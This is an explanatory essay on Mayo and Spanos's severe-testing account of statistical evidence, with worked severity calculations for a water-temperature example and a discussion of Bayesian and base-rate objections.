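# Severe testing as a standard for trusting scientific models

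## What it means for a test to be severe

Severe testing is an account of scientific evidence in which data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos developed it, largely to interpret the statistical tests that scientists already use. Its main rival is the Bayesian view, in which support depends on how probable the evidence makes the claim.

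Between 2007 and 2010, Duke University ran clinical trials based on a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given cancer patient. The usual check on such a model is to fit it to one part of the data and test it on the rest. According to Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a student later revealed that the developers had kept only the samples the model fitted best and thrown out more than half. The model passed its check, but with samples chosen this way it could hardly have failed. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the two parts of the data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

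Mayo's contrasting example is her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales. Their readings agree closely, and each rises by three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. When she returns, all three scales show a gain of four to five pounds and still weigh the books correctly. A faulty scale would have given a different reading from the other two or the wrong weight for the books, so if she had not gained weight, this procedure would very probably have revealed the error.

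### The severity requirement

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state the requirement as two conditions. A hypothesis H passes a severe test T with data x if:

- **S-1:** x agrees with H; and
- **S-2:** were H false, T would very probably have given a result that agrees less well with H than x does.

The probability in S-2 is the severity of the test, and for simple statistical models one can calculate it.

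S-1 excludes irrelevant data. For example, heads is an improbable result for a coin that lands heads only one time in twenty, but it isn't evidence that a diabetes drug works, because heads would be no more likely if the drug worked.

S-2 is the more important condition. On her blog, Error Statistics, Mayo applies it to the pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010. Suppose the crew kept lowering the pressure until they got the reading they hoped for, when they could have run a more stringent acoustic test. Suppose also a dangerously leaking well would give such a reading 80% of the time (the figure is Mayo's illustration). Then the claim that any leak was within safe bounds has passed with a severity of only 0.2. The reading agrees with the claim, but a well about to blow out would probably have given the same reading.

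Mayo's principle, which builds on these conditions, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence for the claim if the method had little or no capacity to find flaws in it, even if they existed. Mayo thinks everyone can accept this much. In the strong form, if a claim passes a test that was highly capable of finding flaws, and the test finds few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. The strong form is more demanding because anyone who uses it has to know what the test was capable of finding.

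Repeating a study does not make it a severe test if every repetition has the same bias. For years, observational studies of hormone replacement therapy found that women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease. Those women were also healthier, better educated and less often obese than women who did not take them, so each new study had the same bias. A large randomised trial then found that the therapy raised the risk of heart disease and breast cancer. The earlier studies agreed with one another, but they had almost no chance of detecting this error.

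### What Mayo took from Popper, and what she changed

The word "severe" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that no number of observations can justify a general law, and that science does not need such justification. Instead, scientists propose bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them and try to refute them. A theory that survives is "corroborated", which, as the philosopher John Norton points out, means only that it has survived severe testing. *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo 2006) opens with a passage in which Popper accepts observations as support only if they result from serious attempts at refutation, above all attempts to find faults where background knowledge would lead us to expect them.

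Popper never explained what makes an attempt to refute a theory serious. He wrote in 1959 that nobody could formalise the requirement that such attempts be sincere. Later, in a letter to Mayo, he proposed that a theory passes a severe test when it entails a result that no existing theory had predicted. The philosopher John Worrall had already shown a flaw in this criterion, under which only the first theory to explain a result can get credit for it, however good the test.

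A second gap matters more to anyone who wants to use a theory. Popper denied that surviving tests is a reason to rely on a hypothesis. Corroboration is a report on past performance, and the hypothesis may fail tomorrow. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon regarded prediction as the crucial test for any philosophy that rejects induction, and he thought Popper's failed it. Conjectures and Refutations' *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) reprints his argument. Observation reports concern the past and contain no predictions. A general law does yield predictions, but on Popper's own terms, observations that fail to refute a law lend it no support, so nobody has a rational basis for expecting what it predicts. Popper's followers answer that they know of nothing more rational than accepting the best-tested hypothesis. Mayo replies that the best-tested hypothesis so far may still be poorly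 tested.

Mayo grounds reliance on a claim in the test it has passed. An error probability is how often a test procedure would lead to a given mistake over repeated use. If we can show that a procedure would rarely pass a false claim of a certain kind, then a pass is a reason to rely on the claim. This requires induction, which Popper had hoped to avoid. Mayo and Spanos readily accept that showing a test to have low error probabilities is itself an inductive matter. For the bathroom scales, the induction seems easy to justify, because the scales could be checked against books of known weight. A sceptic who insists that scales go wrong only with objects of unknown weight has to suppose that they all err together on just those objects. The sceptic is much harder to dismiss when there is nothing like the books to check an instrument against.

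### Error probabilities

Statisticians have names for the main error probabilities, which one example can illustrate. In the 1920s, Muriel Bristol-Roach claimed that she could taste whether the milk had gone into her cup before the tea, and the statistician Ronald Fisher tested her. Suppose he gives her 16 cups in random order and will credit her with some ability if she gets at least 12 right. The hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is that she is guessing and has a 0.5 probability of being right on each cup.

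A **type I error** is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means concluding that Bristol-Roach has an ability when she is only guessing. The probability of this error is about 0.04, because a guesser gets 12 or more cups right about 4% of the time. A **type II error** is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis. If Bristol-Roach can identify eight cups in ten, she will still get fewer than 12 right about 20% of the time. **Power** is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. The power is about 0.8 if she can identify eight cups in ten, but only 0.17 if she can identify six in ten. If she fails the test, Fisher therefore has fairly good grounds to conclude that she lacks a strong ability, but almost no grounds to rule out a slight one.

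The **p-value** is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from its prediction as the one observed. If she gets nine of 16 cups right, the p-value is 0.4, because someone guessing would do at least that well 40% of the time. (According to Mayo, she actually got every cup right.) A p-value is not the probability that she was guessing, though people often read it that way. The calculation is also correct only if she took the test once. If she takes it ten times and reports the best round, that round's p-value is far too small, because someone guessing will often have one good round in ten. Mayo calls choices like this, which lower a test's capacity to expose error, biasing selection effects.

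### Bayesian probabilities

Bayesians assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. The **prior** is the probability of a hypothesis before one takes the data into account, the **posterior** its probability afterwards, and **Bayes' theorem** leads from one to the other:

$$P(H\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(x\mid H)\,P(H)+P(x\mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Popper used a die to show that "confirmed" can mean either that evidence has made a hypothesis more probable than before or that the hypothesis is now more likely than not. Let H be the hypothesis that a fair die has landed on six, with a prior of 1/6, and let x be the news that the number is even. The probability of x is 1 if H is true and 2/5 if H is false, since two of the other five faces are even. The **Bayes factor**, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, is 1 divided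 by 2/5, or 2.5. The news doubles the probability of a six to 1/3, but a six is still less likely than not.

The **likelihood principle** is the thesis that the evidence in observed data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. Bayesians have generally held it, and severe testers reject it. An example from the statistician Richard Royall illustrates the disagreement. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards, turns over the top one and finds the ace of diamonds. This result was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a probability of only 1/52 if the pack is normal. The Bayes factor is therefore 52 in favour of the trick pack.

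One person named the ace of diamonds before the card was turned. With a normal pack, she would have been wrong 51 times out of 52. Another person waited to see the card and then proposed a pack made up entirely of that card. Even with a normal pack, he will always find a factor of 52 in favor of a trick pack, so the severity of his test is zero. Yet the card's probabilities under a trick pack and a normal pack, 1 and 1/52, are the same for both people, so by the likelihood principle they have the same evidence.

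Royall accepted this but distinguished evidence from belief. He said that anyone who thinks trick packs are rare will give them a low prior and end up with a low posterior. That avoids the silly conclusion about the cards. Mayo objects that a prior attaches to the hypothesis, which is the same whether someone named it before or after looking, so a low prior cannot distinguish the two cases. She adds that explanations made up after the fact are often very believable, and nobody will give those a low prior.

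The reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks she conflates two questions that Royall had separated: what to believe and what the data indicate. He also notes that people can tailor a hypothesis to fit the data in any school of statistics. That is true, but it does not fully answer her complaint, because she wants a measure of evidence that changes when someone does this. Error probabilities change in that case, while the Bayes factor stays at 52.

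### Three jobs for probability

Much of this dispute is about what probability is for, and Mayo distinguishes three uses. In *probabilism*, probability measures how believable a claim is, either on its own or compared with a rival. In *performance*, it measures how rarely a method goes wrong in the long run. In *probativeness*, which Mayo favors, it measures how well a particular test has probed a particular claim.

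A claim can be probable without having been well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, well before 2012, but they had not tested for it properly until about then. Long-run performance can also mislead. In an old joke against the methods that Mayo defends, a man trusts the reading of his broken radiation meter because he usually uses one that works. The reading is worthless even though his error rate is low on average. Mayo therefore treats a low long-run error rate as necessary for a good test but not sufficient. The procedure must also have been capable of revealing the mistake in question on the occasion it was used.

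How severely a claim has been tested is different from how probable it is. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but a crude test can probe both poorly, and both then have low severity.

Mayo and Spanos define severity for a test, a result and a claim together, so changing any one of them may change the severity. The three scales severely test the claim that Mayo gained weight. The same readings are poor evidence that she gained 4.6 pounds, because the scales differ from one another by up to a pound, and they are no evidence about what she ate in Britain. People use a model to make many claims, and a test that probes one may not probe the next, so a model has no severity of its own. Mayo's extreme example joins general relativity's prediction of how much the sun bends starlight to a claim about how the brain disease kuru spreads. Eclipse photographs may severely test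 the prediction, but they test the combined claim with minimal severity, because they could not have shown the kuru claim to be wrong.

How far well-tested parts can add up to a well-tested whole is disputed. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member, so trust should fall as claims are added. Mayo answers with the example of the scales, where the conclusion is more secure than any single reading because the other instruments would have revealed a fault in any one of them. The reviewer replies that she does not say when the parts reinforce one another and when they only add risk. Until someone specifies those conditions, whether a model is good is too broad a question to test, and the better question is which of the claims people make with it are justified by testing.

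## Computing severity: the temperature of discharged water

The bathroom scales provided a severe test without any need to calculate its severity. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo reworks an example from her book in which the calculation takes one line. After an accident at a water plant, inspectors want to know whether the water it discharges is hot enough to harm the ecosystem. The true mean temperature, μ, should be no higher than 150°F. The inspectors take 100 readings at random times. Individual readings vary around μ with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, which the example treats as known. The average of 100 readings has a much smaller standard deviation, called the standard error, of 10/√100 = 1 degree.

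The inspectors are testing the hypothesis that μ is at most 150. They will reject it if their readings average 152 or more, which is two standard errors above 150. If μ is exactly 150, the probability that they will reject it, making a type I error, is about 2.3%.

Suppose the readings average 152. The inspectors reject the hypothesis and conclude that the water is too hot. They still don't know whether it is half a degree or five degrees too hot. The difference matters because, in Mayo's example, a temperature of 153 would be a full emergency.

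### The severity function

Mayo and Spanos write severity as SEV(test, outcome, claim). Here the test and the outcome are fixed, and the claims have the form "μ is above m" for different values of m. Condition S-2 calls for the probability of a worse fit if the claim is false. A worse fit with "above m" is a lower average than the one observed. If the claim is false, μ could be m or anything below it. A low average is least probable when μ equals m, so the calculation uses that value as the worst case:

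$$\text{SEV}(\mu>m)=\Pr(\bar X\le \bar x;\ \mu=m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar x-m}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

Here x̄ is the average the inspectors measured, X̄ stands for the averages they could have measured, and SE is the standard error. Φ(z) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre.

Take the claim that μ is above 151. The observed average of 152 is one standard error above 151, and 84% of a normal distribution lies below that point. So if the water were really at 151, 84% of samples would have given a lower average than this one. The severity is 0.84. The other claims work the same way:

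| Claim | (152 − m) / SE | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| μ is above 150 | 2 | 0.977 |
| μ is above 151 | 1 | 0.84 |
| μ is above 152 | 0 | 0.5 |
| μ is above 153 | −1 | 0.16 |

Severity falls as m rises. It is near 1 when m is well below the observed average, 0.5 when m equals the average, and near 0 when m is well above it. The inspectors have good evidence that the water is above 150 and fair evidence that it is above 151. They have poor evidence that it is above 153, because water at 153 would give an average higher than 152 in 84% of samples.

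The severity curve shifts with the data. If the readings had averaged 153, "above 151" would have passed with severity 0.977 and "above 152" with 0.84. The original test's result is "reject" whether the average is 152 or 153. The statistician James Berger complained that error probabilities in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who devised this kind of test, do not vary fully with the data. Mayo's blog post *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025) offers severity as the answer to this complaint.

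### When the result is not significant

Now suppose the readings average 151. This is below the cut-off of 152, so the inspectors do not reject the hypothesis that μ is at most 150. The plant's manager wants to announce that the water complies with the limit.

The result does agree with compliance, so it meets condition S-1. For S-2, the worse fit is now a higher average, and the calculation uses the other side of the curve:

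$$\text{SEV}(\mu\le m)=\Pr(\bar X> \bar x;\ \mu=m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\bar x}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

The claim "at most 150" has severity Φ(−1), or 0.16. Water just over the limit would produce an average above 151 only 16% of the time, so the readings give almost no reason to rule it out. "At most 151" has severity 0.5, and "at most 152" has 0.84. The first whole-degree bound to pass with high severity is "at most 153", at 0.977. The manager can properly announce that the water is probably not in the emergency range.

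Mayo and Spanos call the manager's mistake the **fallacy of acceptance**, which means treating a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it. They think it is most tempting when the hypothesis describes something people want, such as the absence of extra risk. Neyman had warned against it in the 1950s. He advised looking at the power of the test, and treating a non-significant result as support for the hypothesis only if the test would very probably have detected a discrepancy of the size that matters.

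Power gives a usable but crude answer, because it is the same for every result that falls short of the cut-off. The power of this test against a true mean of 153 is 0.84, so after any non-significant result, the claim that the mean is at most 153 has a severity of at least 0.84. Its severity is 0.977 if the observed average is 151, and 0.999 if it is 150.

In this test, though not in every test, the severities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. When the data do not distinguish between them, both have a severity of 0.5.

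### When the result is significant

The **fallacy of rejection** takes two forms. One is jumping from a statistical result to an explanation of it. An average of 152 is evidence that the water is above 150, but not that a failed pump caused this, because a blocked pipe would have produced the same readings. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained that researchers in his field habitually made this jump, treating a result significant at the 0.001 level as if it gave their theory support of about 0.999.

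In the other form, people take "significant" to mean "large", and they are often more impressed if the sample was large too. Suppose the inspectors take 10,000 readings. The standard error shrinks to 10 divided by 100, or 0.1 degrees, and the two-standard-error cut-off falls to 150.2. An average of exactly 150.2 is then just as significant as 152 was with 100 readings, and "above 150" passes with the same severity of 0.977. But the severity drops to 0.84 for "above 150.1" and 0.5 for "above 150.2". For "above 151" it is Φ(−8), which is practically zero, whereas a result of the same significance with 100 readings gave that claim a severity of 0.84.

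In a similar example, Mayo and Spanos compare samples of 25, 100 and 400 whose results are all only just significant. The severity for the same discrepancy falls from 0.93 to 0.83 to 0.5 as the sample grows. But if 10,000 readings averaged 152, the evidence for "above 151" would be overwhelming, so this isn't an argument for small samples. The problem arises only when someone reports the significance level without saying how far the average was from 150.

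Relying on power is misleading here too, but in the opposite direction from before. When a result lands exactly on the cut-off, the severity of the claim "above m" is 1 minus the test's power against m. So the more easily a test detects a given discrepancy, the weaker the evidence from a barely significant result that a discrepancy that large exists.

### Auditing the assumptions

All these numbers depend on the standard error being 1 degree, which depends on the readings being independent. Mayo calls a value such as 0.977 only an "indication" of severity until someone has audited the test.

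Suppose the inspectors took their readings in quick succession instead of at random times. Neighbouring readings would then resemble each other. If consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the standard error of the average roughly doubles, to 2 degrees. The 100 readings now carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. An average of 152 is only one standard error above 150, so the severity of "above 150" falls from 0.977 to 0.84. The probability of a type I error, which the inspectors believe to be 2.3%, is 16%.

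A biasing selection effect also lowers severity. If the inspectors took ten separate samples of 100 readings and reported only the hottest, the severity of "above 150" would be the probability that all ten averages stay below 152 when μ is 150. That probability is 0.977^10, or about 0.79, even though a calculation from the reported sample alone still gives 0.977.

The inspectors can test their assumptions by the same logic, using what statisticians call misspecification tests. To check whether the readings are independent, they can calculate the correlation between successive readings, then shuffle the order thousands of times on a computer and recalculate the correlation each time. If the readings are independent draws from one distribution, every order was equally likely, so the correlation in the real order should not stand out from the correlations in the shuffled ones.

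Both fallacies are possible here as well. If the real order stands out, the inspectors have learned that something is wrong with the assumptions, but not what, and Mayo and Spanos warn against inferring one particular pattern of dependence from such a result. If the real order does not stand out, the inspectors still have to ask how much dependence the check would have detected. For example, if the correlation between successive readings comes out at 0.05 in a set of 100, the claim that the true correlation is below 0.3 passes with a severity of about 0.99. A correlation of 0.3, fading as before, would reduce the severity of "above 150" to about 0.93. So the inspectors only need to show that any dependence between their readings is too weak to change the answer much.

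The check has assumptions that may need checking too, but two things keep this process short in practice. First, a check can assume less than the test it supports. The shuffling works whether or not the readings follow a normal distribution, and it doesn't require knowing their standard deviation. Second, Mayo and Spanos accept a statistical model that has survived stringent probing as adequate for testing the original hypothesis, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is true. The checking can stop when the violations that remain possible are too small to matter.

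That practical stopping point is available only where a check can detect the error in question. Suppose the thermometer is wrong by the same amount every time. If errors in thermometers of this kind have a standard deviation of about 1.7 degrees, the true standard error is again about 2. No analysis of the 100 readings would reveal the thermometer's error, and taking 10,000 readings would not help, since all of them would be off by the same amount. The inspectors need a second instrument or water of known temperature, much as Mayo needed her three books.

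Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, agree that researchers can test assumptions in this way, but see two remaining problems. First, researchers usually calculate error probabilities as if they had fixed the model in advance, but they often choose it after looking at the data. Correcting for this requires a list of all the choices they could have made, which seldom exists. The second problem is that several models can pass every check and still disagree. Gelman and Hennig cite the statistician Laurie Davies's analysis of copper measurements in drinking water, in which three differently shaped distributions all fit the data well but lead to vastly different confidence intervals for the quantity of interest.

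The second problem is less serious for the water plant. The average of 100 independent readings is nearly normally distributed for most shapes that the individual readings might have, so the choice of shape hardly affects the severity. Dependence between readings and calibration affect it much more, so auditors should concentrate on those. Gelman and Hennig's objection still applies to estimates that depend more on the shape, and for those, analysts should report the results under each model that has not been ruled out.

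### Does it matter what is normal?

Suppose that water normally leaves the plant at 100°F. A mean of 152 now looks far more alarming, yet the severity of "above 153" is still 0.16 because the formula doesn't include the normal temperature. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) make this their main objection to Mayo's measure in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They say that if 100 is normal and an emergency begins at 153, a mean of 152 plainly calls for countermeasures. They conclude that one must judge evidence relative to a default or competing hypothesis, and that Mayo's measure fails to do so.

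Mayo answers that the default remains part of the analysis. The inspectors report the test of their original hypothesis along with the severities, and if that hypothesis were "at most 100", the average would be more than 50 standard errors above 100. She would first suspect a faulty thermometer. If the water were at 153, anyone who inferred "above 153" from averages of 152 or more would be wrong 84% of the time, whatever temperature is normal.

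She also thinks the objection rests on a mistake, which she calls the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. This is the mistake of taking data as good evidence for one hypothesis because a rival fits much worse, when the two don't cover all the possibilities. An average of 152 is enormously more probable if μ is 153 than if μ is 100, and the same is true if μ is 154. Neither comparison helps to decide between 153 and 151.

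Mayo has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree once evidence and action come apart.

Countermeasures can be right even without evidence that the water is above 153, because "at most 153" passes with a severity of only 0.84, which is weak protection when a higher temperature would be an emergency. A Bayesian who expected a temperature around 100, give or take 50 degrees, would give "at most 153" a posterior probability of about 0.85 after seeing the readings, close to Mayo's figure. The objection does show that the inspectors cannot use the severity function to decide which value of m matters. They have to get the figure of 153 from an ecologist.

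Van Dongen and his colleagues also object that a test is stringent only relative to a stated alternative. Observing one white swan is a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" against the alternative that all swans are black, but a weak test against the alternative that fewer than 80% are white. They go on to redefine severity in Bayesian terms, using the specificity of the competing predictions. Mayo replies that every claim already has an alternative, which is its denial within the statistical model. A single white swan rules out "all black" but almost no other percentage, so on her account "90% are white" has hardly been tested.

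### Is severity a p-value under another name?

If the inspectors take "at most 151" as their null hypothesis, an average of 152 has a p-value of 0.16. The severity of "above 151" is 1 minus 0.16, or 0.84. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, show that in general the severity of a one-sided claim is 1 minus the p-value of its denial.

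Mayo does not dispute this. She says in her book that varying the null hypothesis could give the same numbers, and in her 2025 paper she presents severity as a way to fill a gap in how people use p-values. Someone who already calculates a p-value for every relevant null hypothesis gains no new information from the severity function. But the usual practice is to report one p-value for one hypothesis, which encourages both fallacies. Mayo's rule is to report at least one claim that the data do not warrant, and she suggests "above the observed average", which has a severity of 0.5, as a standard warning.

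Cella and Martin have a more serious complaint, which is that the inspectors choose which claims to examine after seeing the result, and the method does not control how often this whole procedure leads to an error. When the first test is not significant, they say, Mayo in effect treats a p-value as a measure of support. If the first test has already used up the permitted error rate, the overall rate can stay within it only if no upper bound on the temperature is given any support. They concede that this is unsatisfactory and propose a different calculation that does not start from a one-sided test.

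Suppose the water plant's inspectors assert every claim that passes with a severity of at least 0.95. They will assert a false lower bound at most 5% of the time, and a false upper bound at most 5% of the time. If they choose between lower and upper bounds after seeing the data, they will therefore go wrong at most 10% of the time. Cella and Martin's alternative brings this limit back to 5%. With an average of 151, it moves the upper bound that passes at 0.95 from about 152.6 to about 153.0. Their criticism is correct, but in this example it can be met by widening the bounds slightly, without changing the reasoning.

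### What happens as readings accumulate

The philosopher Clark Glymour begins *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026) by correcting the common description of severity as "attained power", meaning power recalculated with the observed result in place of the fixed cut-off. The two formulas coincide after a non-significant result, though Glymour holds that the concepts differ even there. After a significant result, severity is 1 minus attained power. With an observed average of 152, the attained power against 153 is 0.84, while the severity of "above 153" is 0.16. Anyone who mixed them up would take a poorly supported claim for a well supported one. The correction applies to loose descriptions more than to the original definition, since Mayo and Spanos noted the "1 minus" relation in 2006.

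The power of a test against any fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the cut-off stays fixed while the distribution of results moves away from it. Severity uses the observed result as its cut-off, which moves with the distribution. Glymour's main conclusion is that severity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every sample size, so 0.2 is as probable as 0.9. A fixed standard such as "severity above 0.95" would then accept 5% of claims regardless of sample size. He proposes a standard that rises towards 1 as the sample grows.

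The derivation is valid, but it contains a restrictive assumption. It draws the data from a world in which μ equals m, the exact boundary of the claim. For n readings with standard deviation σ, one can write the severity of "above m" as

$$\text{SEV}(\mu>m)=\Phi\!\left(Z+\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu-m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If μ equals m, the second term vanishes and Φ(Z) is uniform, as Glymour says. If μ is greater than m, the second term grows with the sample and severity tends to 1. If μ is less than m, it tends to 0. The table gives the probability that "above 150" passes with a severity of at least 0.95:

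| True mean | 100 readings | 400 readings | 2,500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.4% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 150 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 151 | 26% | 64% | 99.96% |

Only the middle row shows the behaviour that Glymour describes. His contrast between severity and power is also uneven, because he considers power when the truth is some way from the null hypothesis and severity when the truth is exactly on the boundary of the claim. An ordinary test at the 5% level behaves like the middle row too, because if μ is exactly 150, it wrongly rejects "at most 150" 5% of the time at any sample size. Glymour draws this parallel when he compares his rising standard to a significance level that shrinks as the sample grows.

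Someone who wants the middle row to go to zero can adopt his remedy, for instance by requiring a severity of 0.99 with 100 readings and 0.9999 with 10,000. He adds that no single schedule works uniformly, because the standard must rise faster for claims whose boundary is close to the null value. That does not seem right for this example, because a claim whose boundary is exactly the true value passes a standard of 0.99 at most 1% of the time, wherever the boundary lies. But no schedule can guarantee that claims will pass when they are true by only a tiny margin.

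A larger sample gives the inspectors a tighter lower bound at the same severity. The highest lower bound that passes with severity 0.95 is about 1.6 degrees below the observed average with 100 readings, and about 0.16 degrees below it with 10,000.

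## A hard exam and a low base rate: severity against posterior probability

The severity calculations for the water plant used no information about how often such plants discharge overheated water. Many Bayesians think leaving out such information is a mistake, and one of their best-known counterexamples concerns an exam. In a town called Fewready, only one student in 1,000 is prepared for college. Isaac, a student picked at random from the town, passes an exam that every prepared student passes but only 5% of unprepared students pass. The exam seems to be a severe test of the claim that he is prepared, yet he is almost certainly unprepared.

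The philosopher Colin Howson published this objection in 1997, using a medical test instead of an exam. According to the blog post *Howson's Argument Against the Severity Requirement* (2011), he was the first to direct it at Mayo's account in print, though critics had long made the same point against significance tests. The philosopher Peter Achinstein took up the objection, and he and Mayo argued about Isaac for years.

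### Three numbers from one result

Failing the exam would agree less well with the claim "Isaac is prepared" than passing it does. If he is unprepared, he will fail with probability 0.95, so when he passes the exam, the claim passes with severity 0.95. The probability of passing the exam is 1 if he is prepared and 0.05 if he isn't, so the Bayes factor is 20 in favor of his being prepared.

The posterior also depends on the base rate, meaning how common preparedness is in the population that Isaac comes from. With the base rate as the prior,

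$$P(\text{prepared}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{1\times 0.001}{1\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 0.02$$

Counting students gives the same answer. Of 100,000 students in Fewready, 100 are prepared and all of them pass. Of the other 99,900, 5% pass, which is 4,995. So 5,095 students pass, and about 2% of them are prepared.

These numbers answer different questions. The severity is how reliably the exam would have caught Isaac if he were unprepared. The Bayes factor is how far a pass should shift the odds, whatever they were before. The posterior is the share of prepared students among those in Fewready who pass. Only the posterior changes if Isaac comes from somewhere else:

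| Share of students who are prepared | Severity | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 |

In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, the Bayesian statistician Christian Robert (2011) doesn't see why a p-value would meet the severity requirement if a Bayes factor would not. He has a point for this exam. Because every prepared student passes, the Bayes factor is 1 divided by (1 minus the severity), and neither number depends on a prior. That formula no longer links the two once "unprepared" covers many degrees of preparation with different chances of passing. The Bayes factor then needs a weight for each degree, whereas severity uses only the degree with the highest chance of passing.

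### Why Bayesians want the base rate

If a college admits everyone from Fewready who passes, about 98% of those students will be unprepared. The exam's 5% error rate is the share of unprepared students who pass, but the college needs to know the share of passing students who are unprepared. Confusing the two is called the **base-rate fallacy**. Howson argued that Mayo's account commits this fallacy because it treats a pass as good grounds for a claim that has a 2% chance of being true.

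Even with a more stringent test, the posterior probability stays low if the property is rare enough. In one of Achinstein's examples, a disease affects one person in ten million. A test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 50,000. The claim that someone with a positive result has the disease passes with a severity of 0.99998 and a Bayes factor of 40,000, but its posterior probability is only 0.004.

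Achinstein's complaint is more modest than Howson's. He says that people want evidence to give them a good reason to believe something, and a severe test does not do that if the posterior probability remains low. The objection should also trouble someone who cares only about error rates. In Fewready, relying on the exam misclassifies 4,995 of 100,000 students, while calling everyone unprepared misclassifies only 100.

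Mayo answers this in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014). Calling every student unprepared is rarely wrong, but it doesn't distinguish prepared students from unprepared ones. If Isaac's low posterior probability of being prepared counts as evidence that he is unprepared, even though he passed, then a fail would have been evidence of the same thing. The claim that he is unprepared has then passed a test it could not fail, because either result would have supported it.

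Most Bayesians can accept this. They usually define evidence for a claim as anything that makes it more probable, and the pass raised Isaac's probability from 0.001 to 0.02. Mayo notes that the conflict then largely disappears. The conflict remains for Achinstein, who requires evidence to make a claim probable.

In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (2025), the philosopher Corey Dethier doubts that a high posterior is all that people want. Someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be 99.99% sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that he *knows* it will lose, because he would believe the same thing if he held the winning ticket. Dethier argues that error probabilities measure how far a belief depends on the truth in this way. This shows that Achinstein needs a further argument that only the posterior matters, though it doesn't show that a posterior of 0.02 is harmless.

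### Is "Isaac is prepared" a statistical hypothesis?

Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, replies that examples like this contain no statistical test. A statistical hypothesis is about an unknown feature of the process that produces the data, such as the proportion of boys among newborn babies. "Isaac is prepared" describes an event, like one particular baby being a boy, and his exam result is a single observation. The example supplies every relevant proportion, so there is nothing left to learn about the process, and anyone can deduce the 2% from those proportions. Mayo had likewise written in 1997 that error statisticians can use a prior when it rests on a known frequency.

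Dethier concludes that this reply defeats Howson's charge. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all treated problems with a known base rate as a separate kind, and modern textbooks do the same. But the argument continues in *On Frequentist Testing*, where Spanos (2024) tries to correct what he sees as confusions in a textbook by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum.

The reply is less successful as a defence of severity, because Mayo applies the severity requirement far outside statistical models. If three bathroom scales can severely test the claim that one woman has gained weight, it is hard to see why an exam cannot test the claim that one student is prepared. Spanos says that a claim about an individual needs a different statistical model. Such a model could treat Isaac's preparation as a fixed but unknown quantity and the exam as an instrument for measuring it, and the severity would again be 0.95.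 So the example still raises the question of how much weight someone who also knows the base rate should give that 0.95.

### From the town to the student

Mayo has other replies that do not depend on what counts as a statistical hypothesis. She says it is a fallacy to infer from Fewready's base rate that *Isaac* has a probability of 0.001 of being prepared. The figure describes what happens when someone draws students at random from the town, whereas Isaac is either prepared or not. Achinstein grants this for probabilities that are frequencies, but says he is concerned with how strongly it is reasonable to believe something. He thinks that if all we know about Isaac is that he was drawn at random from the town, our degree of belief that he is prepared should be 0.001.

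Achinstein seems right about that case. Anyone who bets at even odds that each such student is prepared will lose about 98 bets in 100. A commenter on Mayo's blog post asked her about a medical version, in which two patients have the same symptoms and the same positive tuberculosis test, but only one comes from a population where the disease is common. Does the severity differ? Mayo answered that there are many ways to divide people into populations. By her formula, the severity is the same for both patients, so a doctor who looked only at severity would ignore useful information about how common the disease is in each patient's population.

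Her point about populations is stronger outside the idealised example. Isaac belongs to his town, his school, his family and the group of people who choose to take college exams. Another commenter pointed out that students usually take such an exam because they think they are ready. If one in ten of those who choose to take it is prepared, the posterior is 0.69 instead of 0.02. Spanos similarly argues that a patient who asks for a medical test is not a random draw from the population. In practice, anyone who calculates a posterior has to defend their choice of population and should show how much the answer depends on it.

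Mayo also objects that using the base rate demands more of Isaac because of where he lives. Suppose the college requires a posterior of 0.95. A student from a town where half the students are prepared reaches it by passing once. Suppose Isaac takes more exams with the same error rates, and an unprepared student's results are independent. His posterior is 0.29 after two passes, 0.89 after three and 0.99 after four, so he has to pass four exams instead of one. Dethier adds that this should be disturbing in the United States, where a history of segregation has made a person's address a good proxy for race.

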